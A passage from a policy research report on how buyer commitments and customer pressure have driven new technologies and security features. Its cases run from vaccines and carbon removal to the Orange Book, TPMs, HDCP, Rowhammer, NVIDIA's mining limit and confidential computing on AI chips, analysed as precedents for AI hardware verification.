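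Some of that difference has other causes. The World Health Organization had recommended the pneumococcal vaccine before the scheme began, and an earlier campaign had told governments how much harm the disease did. By March 2015, Gavi had also spent $1.18 billion of its ordinary funds on the vaccine, more than the $851 million from the commitment. The comparison makes it likely that the whole effort sped up vaccination, but it can't show how much the commitment contributed.

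#### The third manufacturer

The donors also hoped to attract new manufacturers, and some forecasts had one arriving by 2015 or 2016. UNICEF, which ran the purchasing, held back part of the quantities in the early rounds so that there would be money left for a newcomer. According to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, 70% of the fund remained after the first round. GSK and Pfizer expanded less than they might have, and some countries had to wait for vaccine.

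The newcomer was the Serum Institute of India, whose vaccine qualified in December 2019. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020) reports that the institute agreed to supply 10 million doses a year for ten years at $2 each. That price is 43% less than the original cap. Gavi awarded the institute $75 million of the remaining $262 million.

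The commitment may have encouraged the Serum Institute to continue, but the Gates Foundation had also given it grants. The vaccine is very hard to make because each strain needs its own component, and one manufacturer told the evaluators that the work took a research team of 150 people from the start. Worldwide sales were on course to reach $6.5 billion in 2015, and even a market that size had not yet attracted a third supplier. A subsidy of $1.5 billion spread over many years was unlikely to attract one by itself.

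Critics also think that the donors paid too much. Kremer and colleagues reply that the relevant figure is the lowest price a company would accept, which can be well above its manufacturing cost if, for instance, it fears that richer countries will demand the same discount. Under their assumptions, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if there was at least a 4% risk that the companies would refuse the lower price, because losing the vaccinations would have done so much harm. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both stayed in the program when the price fell to $2.90.

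### Frontier's purchases of carbon removal

Frontier buys carbon removal on behalf of a group of companies. Its suppliers take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it permanently, for example by spreading crushed rock that absorbs the gas or by burying waste plant material. Frontier started in 2022 with a plan to spend $1 billion by 2030, and took the idea from the vaccine commitment. According to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), its members added $915 million in June 2026, which brought the total to $1.8 billion. The buyers in the new round include Stripe, Google, Shopify, Salesforce, H&M Group and the AI developer Anthropic.

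Most of the money goes into offtake agreements, binding contracts to pay an agreed price only if the supplier delivers, so buyers keep their money if the technology fails. A smaller part goes into prepurchases, small early orders that help a young company test its method. Buyers can lose the money they spend on these. NULIFE, a Canadian company that turns waste into oil and stores it underground, received a prepurchase in 2024. A year later, Frontier (2025) arranged a $44.2 million offtake agreement for its members to buy the removal of 122,000 tons of carbon dioxide between 2026 and 2030.

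Frontier's *Progress* shows that by October 2026 suppliers had delivered 91,837 of the 1,835,427 tons of carbon removal under contract, or 5%. The contracts were worth $679 million, an average of about $370 a ton. More than two-thirds of the deliveries had come since November 2025.

The 5% delivery rate is low partly because many of the tons aren't due yet. Arbor, a Californian company with a $41 million contract, doesn't expect to open its plant until 2028. But Frontier's *Annual update 2025* (2026) reports that many suppliers missed dates or delivered less than they had promised. Their equipment performed worse at larger scale, the registries that certify removals were slow, and sites for storing the carbon dioxide weren't ready. Frontier's suppliers did begin building plants in 2025 that could remove another 1.4 million tons a year, about 60 times what they delivered that year.

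Frontier says the field grew from about a dozen companies in 2022 to hundreds in 2026. It can't claim credit for all of that growth, because it was never the only customer. In 2025, Microsoft bought roughly 90% of all carbon removal credits, according to CDR.fyi's market review, *Reflecting on Progress*. Frontier's influence on individual suppliers is easier to believe. Of the seven suppliers that received offtake agreements from Frontier in 2025, five had never had one from anybody else, and a company with no other large customer would have had trouble raising money for a plant.

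The biggest uncertainty is who will buy carbon removal after Frontier. Removing a billion tons a year would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than voluntary buyers will pay. Frontier now requires each new deal to have a plausible route to lasting demand for this reason, through a law, a regulated carbon market or direct government purchases.

### Comparing the four

| Case | How close the technology was | How well buyers could specify it | Who committed | What the buyers gained privately |
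|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | On sale, but expensive | Exactly | Two government programmes | Lighter missiles and spacecraft |
| EUV lithography | Working machines, too slow for factories | Exactly | Three rival chipmakers | Better chips to sell, and shares in ASML |
| Pneumococcal vaccines | Two in late development, others far off | In detail, with an independent check | Six donors through one shared fund | No commercial gain |
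| Carbon removal | Mostly small pilots | A ton is easy to define but hard to measure | A group of companies through one agency | Credits towards their own climate goals |

Buyers' money brought results fastest where engineers already had something that worked and needed to make more of it, or make it cheaper or quicker, as with the circuits, EUV and the first two vaccines. Where the technology was further away, as with the third vaccine and most carbon removal, deliveries came late or have barely begun. This fits Mowery and Rosenberg's view that demand is necessary but can't replace technical knowledge. The fastest results therefore came where the supplier was most likely to have succeeded without the commitment.

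The buyers that needed the product for themselves accepted more risk. NASA and the Air Force built their plans around an unproven component, and the chipmakers paid for research that might fail. Frontier's members, who gain much less from each ton, mostly pay on delivery. An AI developer would be like the chipmakers if it wanted better protection for its own models, but more like a member of Frontier if it wanted hardware to reassure a foreign government. Anthropic's membership in Frontier shows that at least one AI developer will pay for something that mostly benefits other people, though probably on a modest scale.

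The number of buyers mattered less than whether they acted together. Two large programmes were enough for integrated circuits, and three chipmakers were enough for EUV. The six vaccine donors shared one specification and bought through UNICEF, and Frontier arranges contracts for all its members, so suppliers didn't have to satisfy each payer separately.

### What a commitment needs

A supplier that is considering whether to rely on a promise has to compare what it still needs to spend with what it can expect to receive. It should go ahead if

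**chance of success × promised profit ÷ (1 + r)^years ≥ remaining cost**

Here the promised profit is what the supplier would earn on the promised sales after production costs, *r* is the yearly return its investors require, and the years are how long the supplier has to wait.

Investors who want a 10% annual return would need a promised profit of at least $322 million to fund a device that is five years from completion, needs another $100 million of design work and has a 50% chance of success. If the same device were one year from completion, with $20 million left to spend and a 90% chance of success, about $24 million would be enough. A promise of $50 million would therefore be more than enough to fund the nearly finished device, but far too little to attract investment in the distant one.

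A grant can narrow this gap because it arrives before the supplier spends its own money. If the buyer paid $60 million of the distant device's design cost, it could promise about $129 million instead of $322 million, but it would lose the $60 million if the design failed. The Serum Institute and NULIFE both had early support of this kind along with the promise of later sales, and Boston Consulting Group's evaluators recommend combining the two for complex products at an early stage.

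The supplier also has to believe that the money will be available. The vaccine donors signed legally binding agreements, and the World Bank managed the fund. In Kremer and colleagues' model, the simple version of the subsidy gives the supplier no reason to invest if donors can spend the money on something else, because the donors then treat the fund as their own money when bargaining over the price. A statement by several AI developers that they intend to buy secure chips would have the same weakness.

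Someone other than the buyer and the supplier should decide whether the product meets the specification. This was fairly easy for a circuit, which either works or doesn't. Setting up registries for carbon removal took years, and their delays now hold up deliveries. Tamper resistance would probably be at least as hard to certify as carbon removal, and suppliers could not rely on the proposed purchase commitments for AI hardware until there was an agreed laboratory test.

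Buyers may still want the right not to buy a product that passes the test but turns out to be useless, though any such right is a risk for the supplier. The vaccine scheme let countries refuse to order, and the companies could accept this because Gavi had a record of paying for vaccines and demand was strong. A supplier of verification hardware would have no such record, so it would probably ask for a guaranteed minimum order.

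The payment also has to depend on suppliers delivering whatever is still missing. A prize for the first working device would not get 100,000 of them made, and a subsidy per unit may not either if the only supplier can collect the money slowly. Buyers also have to decide how many suppliers they want. Reserving money for later entrants can bring competition and lower prices, as the Serum Institute's contract did, but it gives early suppliers less reason to expand.

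To cause a supplier to build a product, a commitment also has to come before the supplier has decided to build it. The donors chose pneumococcal vaccines partly because two were nearly ready and would show quick results, so most of their money went to companies that had already decided to make them. A developer that promised to buy a feature already on a chip designer's schedule would get more of it, or get it sooner, but could hardly claim to have caused the designer to build it.

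Finally, the product needs buyers after the initial funding runs out. Commercial customers took over from the missile programme within a few years because cheap circuits had many other uses. Frontier is counting on governments to do the same for carbon removal. Banks and hospitals could later buy hardware that protects its owner, but demand for hardware that proves compliance to an inspector would probably depend on a law or treaty.

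## Cases of security features in computers and chips

Security features can fail even when a supplier puts them in every machine it sells, because customers can leave them switched off. Vaccines and missile circuits mostly can't fail this way. In each of the six cases below, somebody wanted computer or chip makers to add a protection or a restriction. The cases run from a Defense Department programme of the 1980s to a limit NVIDIA placed on its own gaming cards in 2021.

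### The Orange Book

By the 1970s, the US military wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. No commercial operating system could reliably keep a Top Secret file from a user cleared only for Secret, and an Air Force panel estimated in 1972 that this cost the service $100 million a year. The Defense Department first paid contractors to build secure systems, but in the late 1970s it switched to a plan that relied on the market. It would publish criteria, computer makers would design their ordinary products to meet them, and a government centre would rate the results. Lipner (2015) tells this history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. He reviewed the criteria before publication and was later responsible for a project to meet them at Digital Equipment, a large computer maker.

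The criteria came out in August 1983 in an orange cover. They sorted computers into seven classes:

| Class | What the computer had to do |
|---|---|
| D | Little or nothing |
| C1 | Let users decide who else may read or change their files |
| C2 | Also keep a record of what each user does |
| B1 | Label files by classification, and enforce rules that users cannot override |
| B2 | Also follow a clearly defined formal model of security |
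| B3 | Also come with a convincing argument that the design fits the model |
| A1 | Also come with a mathematical proof that the design fits the model |

Under the B1 rules, a program that had read a Secret file could not write to an unclassified one, even if the user told it to. A1 was the most demanding class, but its proof covered only the specification (MacKenzie and Pottinger 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*). Nobody had to prove that the finished program met the specification.

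The centre's staff nicknamed B1 "training wheels". They expected computer makers to start there and move up to the higher classes as customers bought more secure machines. Officials told the industry to expect a strong market once the products existed, but computer makers complained that the government didn't follow up with purchases.

#### Ratings that came too late

Getting a rating took a long time. The people who wrote the criteria used terms that outsiders didn't share, so evaluators repeatedly had to rule on what a phrase meant, and a ruling could take from weeks to years. In *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, Schafer recalls from his time at the centre that rulings always seemed to add requirements. Some makers abandoned products because the hardware had become obsolete while they waited.

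Even RACF, the IBM access-control software that an early draft had named as a likely C2 product, received only a C1. Schafer says this was because customers could turn off the record-keeping to make their computers faster, but Lipner remembers that the discussions at the time were about old data left behind in newly created files.

Digital Equipment conceived an A1 system for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a prototype running in 1984, but full trials with outside users began only in late 1989. By then the VAX model it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer ones, and many customers had moved from shared computers to workstations. Export controls would also have hindered sales, even to close allies. Lipner cancelled the project because he thought the market was too small, though some people working on it disagreed.

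MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which extra work and long evaluations made secure products expensive and out of date, buyers chose other products, and the small market then raised the cost of each copy. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. Honeywell's marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market for a planned successor by at most 5% compared with B3, and the company aimed for B3.

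#### What the agencies bought

The government's own purchases gave suppliers a weak incentive to add security features. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* examined a small sample of 30 government tenders from 1989. Thirteen required bidders to follow official security standards, and five had no security requirements at all. Even agencies that were supposed to buy rated products tended to buy whatever was available, did the job and worked with their existing machines. Computer makers told the committee that customers often described the security features they would like but did not say they would refuse a product without them.

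An agency that insisted on a security feature could run into its own procurement rules. Schafer describes an officer who refused to let the Air Force require a B2-rated operating system. Only Honeywell's Multics had that rating, so the officer considered the requirement anticompetitive. A public buyer under such rules can't require a feature until several suppliers offer it, and the suppliers may be waiting for that demand before they build it. The first tamper-resistant usage meter for AI chips could face the same problem.

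Commercial customers didn't make up for the missing government orders. Banks worried more about people altering their data than about people reading it, and they had no system of clearances for the labels to enforce. The labels could be a nuisance even in the military. In a Navy experiment with secure email, a system that followed the standard security model was almost unusable.

In 1987 the government adopted a new policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", that required agencies to have C2 protection by 1992 on shared computers that held classified or sensitive data. The number of evaluations then grew. Most makers had their standard operating systems rated, so an agency would have had trouble buying one without a C2 rating. C2 features such as individual access controls and activity records are common today, but Lipner leaves open whether computer makers would have added them anyway.

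His figures show that the results fell short of the original aim. From 1984 to 1998, the centre completed 76 evaluations, counting repeat evaluations of the same product. Thirty-two were at C2, 28 at B1, and only 15 at B2 or above. He concludes that the government was not a big enough market to change how companies built their products.

Customers didn't necessarily use a rated product in its secure form. In 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to computers with no network connection and with their floppy drives disabled. Schafer says he and his colleagues couldn't persuade the centre's director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any commercial product from their own approved list.

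#### A secure telephone from the same agency

The National Security Agency, which housed the evaluation centre, did much better with a secure telephone, the STU-III. According to the National Academies, five companies competed to design it and three went on to make it. The phone went on sale less than three years after the contract, although years of research had come first. The price of a secure line fell from more than $10,000 a unit to about $2,000. A secure call needs a secure phone at both ends, so in 1990 the Defense Department bought several thousand more, most of them to lend to its contractors.

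The telephone was a simpler product than a shared computer, which accounts for some of the difference. But the telephone's makers also had a contract and a buyer that was going to use the phones. A company building an A1 operating system had to pay for the work itself, wait for a rating and then hope that agencies would want the result.

### The Trusted Platform Module

A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a small security chip in a personal computer. It stores encryption keys and passwords where ordinary software can't copy them, and it can record what software the computer started with. IBM first put such chips into business computers in 1999, according to eWeek. An industry consortium, now called the Trusted Computing Group, wrote the common specification. ITPro's *What is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)* lists AMD, Dell, Google, Intel, Lenovo and Microsoft among the group's more than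 100 members.

The suppliers were keener than the customers. eWeek reports that the consortium's members promoted the chip to a sometimes sceptical conference audience, while critics said users weren't interested. The chip spread anyway, because computer makers included it in their business PCs whether or not a particular buyer had asked for it. When Dark Reading published *Technology now built into more than 500 million PCs*, most companies still didn't use the chips they owned. A second Dark Reading article, *Trusted Computing Group's hardware authentication technology pervasive, but rarely 'switched on'*, cites estimates that owners had left 99% of the chips off. It doesn't explain the basis for that figure, which is therefore only a rough indication.

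According to Microsoft's *Tip*, written for Windows 7, the TPM was off by default on most computers. An administrator had to restart the machine, turn the chip on in the firmware menu, and then set it up in Windows with an owner password. A company had to repeat this on every computer or buy software to manage it. The chip also had few uses until 2007, when Microsoft released BitLocker, which encrypts a computer's disk and can keep the key in the TPM. BitLocker came only with the more expensive editions of Windows Vista.

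From 2016, Microsoft required makers of new Windows 10 computers to include the newer TPM 2.0 and switch it on, though people could still install Windows 10 on a machine without one. In June 2021 it announced that Windows 11 could not be installed without TPM 2.0 (Practical 365, *Windows 11 TPM Requirement in Context*, 2022). Microsoft gave security as its reason and described the chip as a building block for BitLocker and for Windows Hello, its system for signing in with a face or fingerprint (Windows Central, *Microsoft explains Windows 11 requirement of TPM 2.0*). It repeated the requirement in 2024, as support for Windows 10 was coming to an end (Hosking, 2024).

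By then the requirement cost computer makers very little. New computers had included TPM 2.0 for years, and makers no longer needed a separate chip because firmware on the main processor could do the same job. The requirement mainly affected people with older computers, who had to replace a working machine or stay on Windows 10.

Microsoft could influence computer makers because they need Windows to sell their computers, even though it doesn't buy most of those computers itself. Windows 11's TPM requirement is only partly a success for security. It ensures that a TPM is present in a normal installation, but companies still decide whether to check the chip's record of what software started. That record is the part most like the attestation that a verifier of AI chips would want. SC Media, reporting on more than a billion devices with a TPM or related technology, quotes an analyst who was surprised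 at how few companies had adopted the hardware roots of trust they already owned.

### HDCP copy protection

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection, or HDCP, encrypts video sent from a player to a screen, to prevent people from recording a perfect copy from the cable. Intel developed it and released the first version in 2000. The film studios wanted this protection. They didn't buy the chips that would contain it, but they owned the films that people wanted to watch on high-definition televisions.

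A film and a television are complementary goods, which means that each is worth more to people who have the other. A firm that controls one can withhold it to put pressure on the makers of the other. For films on Blu-ray discs, the pressure travels through a series of licences:

1. The studio encrypts the film on the disc.
2. A company that makes players needs keys to decrypt the film, and it can get them only by signing a licence.
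3. The licence lets the player send the full-quality digital picture only through a protected connection, such as one that uses HDCP.
4. A television maker therefore needs an HDCP licence too, or its customers can't watch the film properly.

The device makers paid for the licences and circuits, and presumably passed the cost on to viewers. HDCP gave viewers no protection, and some found that their older screens wouldn't show new films. Television makers had no obvious reason to add HDCP without pressure from the studios, so this is the clearest example among the six cases of an outside party causing suppliers to build something. A 1998 American law that restricts the sale of tools for getting around copy protection also helped the studios.

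The player starts HDCP encryption whenever a film requires it. Because viewers don't have to switch anything on, HDCP didn't go unused as early TPMs did.

HDCP's protection was weak. Researchers showed in 2001 that an attacker with the keys from about 40 devices could work out the master secret from which the licensing company produced all the others. In 2010 somebody published that secret, and Intel confirmed it was genuine. Device makers kept including HDCP because they still needed the licence to sell players and screens that could show the studios' films. Similarly, a cloud company that installed a usage meter only to qualify for a licence would want the meter to pass the official test but would have little reason to care whether someone could cheat it.

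### Caliptra

Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in October 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment. Google and Microsoft buy many chips for their clouds and also design some of their own, while AMD and NVIDIA mainly sell chips. Customers therefore helped write the specification alongside the suppliers that would have to follow it.

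A cloud company may run processors, AI chips, network cards and storage drives from many suppliers. If each supplier uses its own root of trust, the company has to examine several secret designs and write software to check each kind of attestation. With a common design, it can do much of this once. The firms developing the design also share the cost, which reduces the free-rider problem, though other chip makers can use the result without paying. Publishing the design lets outsiders look for faults, which somewhat helps buyers who can't otherwise judge a chip's security.

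The project released its first complete version in 2024. That October, it announced a second version, which added cryptography intended to resist attacks by quantum computers. A new data-centre chip usually takes several years to develop, so a supplier that waited for the complete design could hardly have brought a product to market much before 2026.

These releases show that the four companies could agree on a design and finish it, but not how many chips contain it or how many buyers refuse a chip whose attestation fails. The TPM's history is a reason not to assume that buyers will refuse such chips just because many chips contain the design. It is also unclear how much customer demand contributed. NVIDIA and AMD already needed roots of trust for their own chips, so without pressure from the cloud companies they would probably have kept using private designs. The cloud companies more likely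 contributed a common, inspectable version of the feature than the feature itself.

Caliptra mainly protects whoever owns or rents the machine. A treaty inspector could also benefit from it, but would still need a way to check that the physical chip matched the published design.

### Rowhammer

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. In 2014 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that a program could change bits in one row by rapidly reading the rows next to it. They found the fault, called Rowhammer, in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The following year, researchers at Google used it to give an ordinary program control of a computer.

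This was an especially serious problem for cloud companies, because they run programs from many customers on the same machine. One customer might be able to corrupt another's memory or break into the cloud company's own software. Cloud companies were also large customers of the few companies that make nearly all computer memory.

The memory makers' main response was a defence called target row refresh. The memory chip detects rows that a program reads unusually often and restores the charge in neighbouring rows before any bits change. The makers kept the details secret, and some advertised their newer memory as free of Rowhammer. Academic researchers then worked out how the defence behaved. In 2020 one team got around it in 13 of 42 modules, and in 2021 another team, using more irregular patterns of reading, changed bits in all 40 modules it tested. So for several years buyers had a feature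 that was switched on but did not fully work, and most of them had no way to find out.

Cloud companies contributed research as well as complaints to the next attempt. In 2021 a team that included Microsoft researchers proposed keeping a counter for every row inside the memory chip, instead of a small list of suspicious rows that an attacker could overwhelm. Google published a new version of the attack the same year. In April 2024 JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, added per-row counting to its standard for DDR5 memory. When a counter gets too high, the chip can signal the processor to pause while it restores the neighbouring rows.

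A standard for a more thorough defence therefore came about ten years after the first public demonstration, and it does not protect memory already in use. In 2025, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google changed bits in all 15 DDR5 modules they tested from SK Hynix, one of the largest memory makers.

Memory makers had their own reason to act, because cells that disturb their neighbours make memory less reliable, and the problem gets worse as cells shrink. They would surely have added some defence without the cloud companies. Pressure from large buyers and public attacks probably did more to bring about the move from a secret defence to a standard one. The delay is still discouraging, because the cloud companies were large, expert buyers protecting their own business, and they bought the component by the million.

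### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many of NVIDIA's gaming cards that gamers couldn't find one at the normal price. In February NVIDIA announced that its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. That day the company also announced a separate line of processors for miners. In May NVIDIA extended the limit to several other cards.

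Gamers had complained about the shortage but hadn't offered to pay more for a card that was bad at mining, and miners hadn't asked for one. The limit suited NVIDIA because it let the company sell one product to gamers and another to miners, much as the railways in Dupuit's example kept second-class passengers out of third class. It could also reduce the number of used gaming cards that would compete with new ones when mining collapsed. NVIDIA sold $550 million worth of the mining processors in the financial year to January 2022, nearly all of it in the first three quarters.

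NVIDIA's limit on Ethereum mining speed loosely resembles a workload monitor, because it had to identify what the owner was computing. NVIDIA said that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another so that users could not remove the limit. Within weeks, the company accidentally released a test driver without it. Mining software later recovered part of the lost speed on other cards, and by May 2022 one mining company offered a program that it said restored all of it. Ethereum stopped using this kind of mining in September 2022, and NVIDIA soon dropped the limit.

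NVIDIA thus quickly designed and sold products that restricted how customers could use them, without an order from anyone or a law requiring it. A supplier that says a usage control is impractical may mean only that it sees no commercial reason to build one. But the miners had a strong financial motive to defeat the limit, and it didn't stop them for long.

### Comparing the six

| Case | Who asked | Who paid | Who gained | Was it used? |
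|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | Defense Department | Computer makers, and the government for evaluations | Mainly agencies with secrets | C2 widely; the higher classes very little |
| TPM | A consortium of suppliers, then Microsoft | Computer makers and buyers | Owners, and Microsoft | Mostly off for years; now needed for Windows 11 |
| HDCP | Film studios | Device makers and viewers | Film studios | Yes, automatically, despite the leaked secret |
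| Caliptra | Two cloud companies and two chip suppliers | The companies that developed it | Buyers of many kinds of chip | Depends on chips that take years to develop |
| Rowhammer defences | Cloud companies and researchers | Memory makers, then buyers | Anyone who shares a computer | Yes, but the first defence was weak |
| Mining limit | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, and perhaps gamers | Yes, until miners got around it |

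Both the successes and the failures include features with shared standards. The Orange Book was a detailed standard with official evaluators, but its higher classes attracted hardly any buyers. Most owners ignored the TPM for years even though it had a common specification. HDCP and the newer Rowhammer defence needed standards because equipment from different makers had to work together, but in both cases somebody also had a strong reason to insist on the feature.

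A few large buyers stood to gain privately from better security, with mixed results. The Defense Department wanted secure computers for itself and had plenty of money, but it was a modest part of a fast-growing market, and its agencies bought unrated machines anyway. When it placed a definite order for secure telephones, it got them. The cloud companies had more influence over memory suppliers, but the first defence they received was still poor. Size and self-interest seem to help mainly when the buyer will refuse the ordinary product or sign a contract for the better one.

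Suppliers adopted security features most widely when another party controlled something they needed, as the studios did with films and Microsoft did with Windows. "C2 by '92" similarly made a rating practically a condition of selling operating systems to the government. In all three cases, suppliers that left the feature out stood to lose existing sales, which is a stronger incentive than a possible premium for including it.

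AI developers have some leverage of this kind. Cloud providers want to offer the leading models to their customers, so a developer could refuse to let a provider host its model on machines without a particular protection. The provider would then have a reason to ask its chip suppliers for that protection. But a developer short of computing power may need the provider more than the provider needs one more model, and a threat to withhold the model would not be believable if the developer couldn't run it elsewhere.

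The features that spread through this kind of control were also cheap to build. HDCP and the TPM needed only a modest circuit or some firmware, and an ordinary operating system could meet C2, whereas A1 took years of specialist work. If Microsoft had required an A1 operating system in every computer, manufacturers would probably not have built any that met the requirement. Six cases are too few to tell how much of the difference came from leverage and how much from the low cost of complying.

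These six cases are also well known because they led to something, even if only an instructive failure. Requests that suppliers quietly declined leave few records, which is the same sampling problem Mowery and Rosenberg found in the early studies of demand. The cases therefore can't show how often customers succeed. Except in the Orange Book case, the companies' motives mostly have to be inferred from what they did.

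Only HDCP and the mining limit had to work against the hardware's owner. Attackers eventually defeated both. They had millions of cheap devices to experiment on and no inspector to stop them, so a guarded data centre would be a harder target. But neither supplier lost many sales when its protection failed, and a supplier of verification hardware would need a customer that stopped buying if the hardware stopped working.

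## Confidential computing in AI chips

Confidential computing is the best candidate for an AI chip safety feature driven by customer demand. NVIDIA introduced it with the H100 and extended it in the next two generations. Its product page *Confidential AI Solutions* now offers the feature to "Frontier Model Builders" (the leading AI developers). No law required NVIDIA to build it. But AI developers don't seem to have been the first to ask for it, and many of the customers who want it have no valuable models to protect and care about keeping their data private.

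### How a protected chip starts and gets its keys

NVIDIA's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which get their data and instructions from an ordinary processor, the CPU, so a cloud has to protect both. According to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), an H100 needs a CPU with a protected mode, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, and a suitable hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines for different customers. The hypervisor can still stop a protected virtual machine, but it isn't supposed to read what is inside.

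*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, describes how the chip starts. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explain how the customer then checks it and releases the keys. In outline:

1. A small security processor on the GPU starts first and checks the firmware's signature.
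2. The GPU and the customer's virtual machine establish a shared secret, from which they derive keys to encrypt the traffic between them.
3. The GPU and the CPU each sign a report, the CPU's covering the virtual machine, and an attestation service compares both with reference values.
4. If they match, a program called a key broker releases the key that decrypts the model.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the model and sends it to the GPU over the encrypted connection.

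If a cloud administrator had replaced the firmware, the GPU's report would not match and the broker would withhold the key. The check usually happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual requests. But the scheme gives whoever runs the broker a lot of power, since they decide which machines count as trustworthy.

Customers also have to take much of the design on trust. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* notes that a 2023 conference talk attributed attestation to one of the chip's processors, while NVIDIA's patents attribute it to another. Egan, in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, complains that hardware suppliers and clouds were developing these protocols with limited input from other security experts.

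### From Hopper to Rubin

| NVIDIA generation | Announced | What the protection covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | 2022 | Start-up, attestation, and traffic between the CPU and GPU |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 2024 | Also the GPU's memory, and links among up to eight GPUs |
| Rubin (NVL72 rack) | 2026 | A whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, with every link encrypted |

Hopper was the first family of GPUs with a trusted execution environment, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). But *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that Hopper's H100 did not encrypt its memory or its direct links to other GPUs, so protected GPUs had to exchange data through the CPU. The largest models need many GPUs working together, so Hopper's protection suited small models better than the large ones most worth stealing. Blackwell added both kinds of encryption, though only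 for groups of up to eight GPUs.

NVIDIA also sold Blackwell in racks of 72 GPUs, but Rubin was its first product to protect a whole rack. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, an NVIDIA executive credits this to the protected mode in Vera, the company's new CPU. AI developers and cloud companies had therefore bought large numbers of Blackwell racks without rack-wide protection. Leaving the feature out can't have lost NVIDIA many sales, though this doesn't prove that buyers were indifferent to it, because NVIDIA offered no protected rack.

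Clouds were slow to offer confidential computing on NVIDIA's chips. According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, only Microsoft and Google offered it on H100s for production use in September 2025, and no cloud offered it on the Blackwell B100. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Corvex, a smaller cloud, was among the first to put B200s with confidential computing into production. By June, Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* listed 11 clouds that were adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

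"Adopting" confidential computing may mean little more than offering it as an option. In a 2025 survey by the research firm IDC for an industry consortium, 18% of organisations used it in production and 57% were testing it, but these figures include ordinary CPUs. Nobody has published the share of AI chips that run in protected mode. Most computer owners left the Trusted Platform Module, an earlier security feature, switched off for years, so protected mode may also go largely unused.

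Other suppliers have approached the problem differently:

- **AMD** makes one of the CPUs that protected NVIDIA systems rely on. For its own MI350 AI chips, released in 2025, it advertises signature-checked start-up, attestation and encrypted traffic between GPUs. *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* (2026) contrasts NVIDIA's rack with Helios, an AMD rack built around open industry standards.
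- **Google** announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models for phone users on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, inside a protected environment.
- **Amazon** relies on Nitro, its system of custom hardware and software for keeping its own staff out of customers' machines. In 2024 it said it planned to extend encrypted processing to Trainium2, its AI chip, and to its Blackwell machines.

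### What the protection costs

Protected GPUs calculate almost as fast as unprotected ones. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a standard multiplication test ran at 99.8% of normal speed on a protected B300. The slowdown comes from communication, because the chips have to encrypt and decrypt whatever they exchange.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs run on one eight-GPU server with confidential computing on and off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the results.

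| Job on B200 chips | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with tuned software | Under 1% |
| Running a model on four GPUs, with tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Running a model on eight GPUs, with tuned software | About 3% |
| Training a model on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Running a model with badly suited software or settings | 30–40% |

The software matters so much because the CPU sends the GPU a long series of small jobs, and protection increases the time needed to send each one from about 3 microseconds to 16. In a test with about 181 jobs in each step of text generation, a step took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When the researchers recorded the whole sequence and sent it as a single job, the step took only 4% longer. Combining jobs this way would help training less because its slowdown comes entirely from encrypted traffic between the GPUs.

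Software that makes an ordinary GPU faster can make a protected one slower. *The Serialized Bridge* gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for running models, which prepares the next step while it is still copying out the results of the last one. This shortens each step by about 3 milliseconds on an ordinary GPU but lengthens it by about 4 on a protected one, where copies have to run one at a time.

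NVIDIA reports that protected Blackwell chips run models at up to 98% of normal speed, which agrees with Asad and Grunseid's results for well-tuned software. With a 3% slowdown, a developer needs about 3% more chips to serve the same customers. With a 10–13% slowdown in training, it needs 11–15% more chips. If the developer spent $10 billion on training chips, protecting all of them would cost another $1.1–1.5 billion. The figure for a large training run could be quite different, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers.

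Confidential computing also disables the tools that show in detail what a GPU is doing, since an attacker could use them to extract secrets. Developers rely on these tools to make their models run faster, so they may be more willing to protect a finished model than one they are still working on.

### Who asked for it

The idea came from researchers at a cloud company as well as from chip designers. In 2018, Microsoft researchers and a colleague in Portugal published Graviton, a design for a protected GPU. Microsoft was already buying NVIDIA's chips for its cloud, and it later worked with NVIDIA to bring protected GPUs to its customers. Microsoft thus resembles one of von Hippel's lead users.

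NVIDIA announced the H100 with confidential computing in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. The company said the feature would protect both AI models and customer data, and mentioned healthcare, finance and shared clouds. Such chips take several years to design, so NVIDIA must have planned the feature when today's leading AI developers were small customers or did not exist. Blackwell followed in March 2024.

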